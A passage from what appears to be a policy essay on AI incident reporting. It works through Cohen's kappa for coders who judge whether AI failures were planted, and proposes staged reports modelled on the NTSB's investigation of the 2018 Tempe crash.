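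These were ordinary software flaws, and judgements about intent are likely to be harder. Comparable measurements for AI incidents are scarce, and anyone who makes them should be careful with raw agreement. Suppose two coders each mark 5 of 100 failures as planted, but agree on only one of them. They still agree on 92 records, because both left 91 unmarked. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for the agreement p_e that chance would produce:

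κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here the observed agreement p_o is 0.92 and the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so κ is about 0.16, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The coders' high agreement is almost useless for finding planted behaviour because it is barely above chance.

A single label wouldn't remove the disagreement. Two people can both write "vulnerability" when only one of them thinks the developer was careless, and their records wouldn't show the difference. The objection is stronger when time is short, because an engineer with 72 hours to file a report shouldn't spend them speculating about a supplier's motives.

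Accident investigators deal with this by reporting in stages. The NTSB published its preliminary report on the Tempe crash in May 2018, about two months after Elaine Herzberg's death. The report described what the car had done, but the board did not determine the probable cause until November 2019. Developers could likewise report the observed behaviour within the legal deadline, enter "not yet known" in the other fields, and update those fields by a fixed date. California and New York already accept amended reports, so the main change would be to make the second report compulsory.
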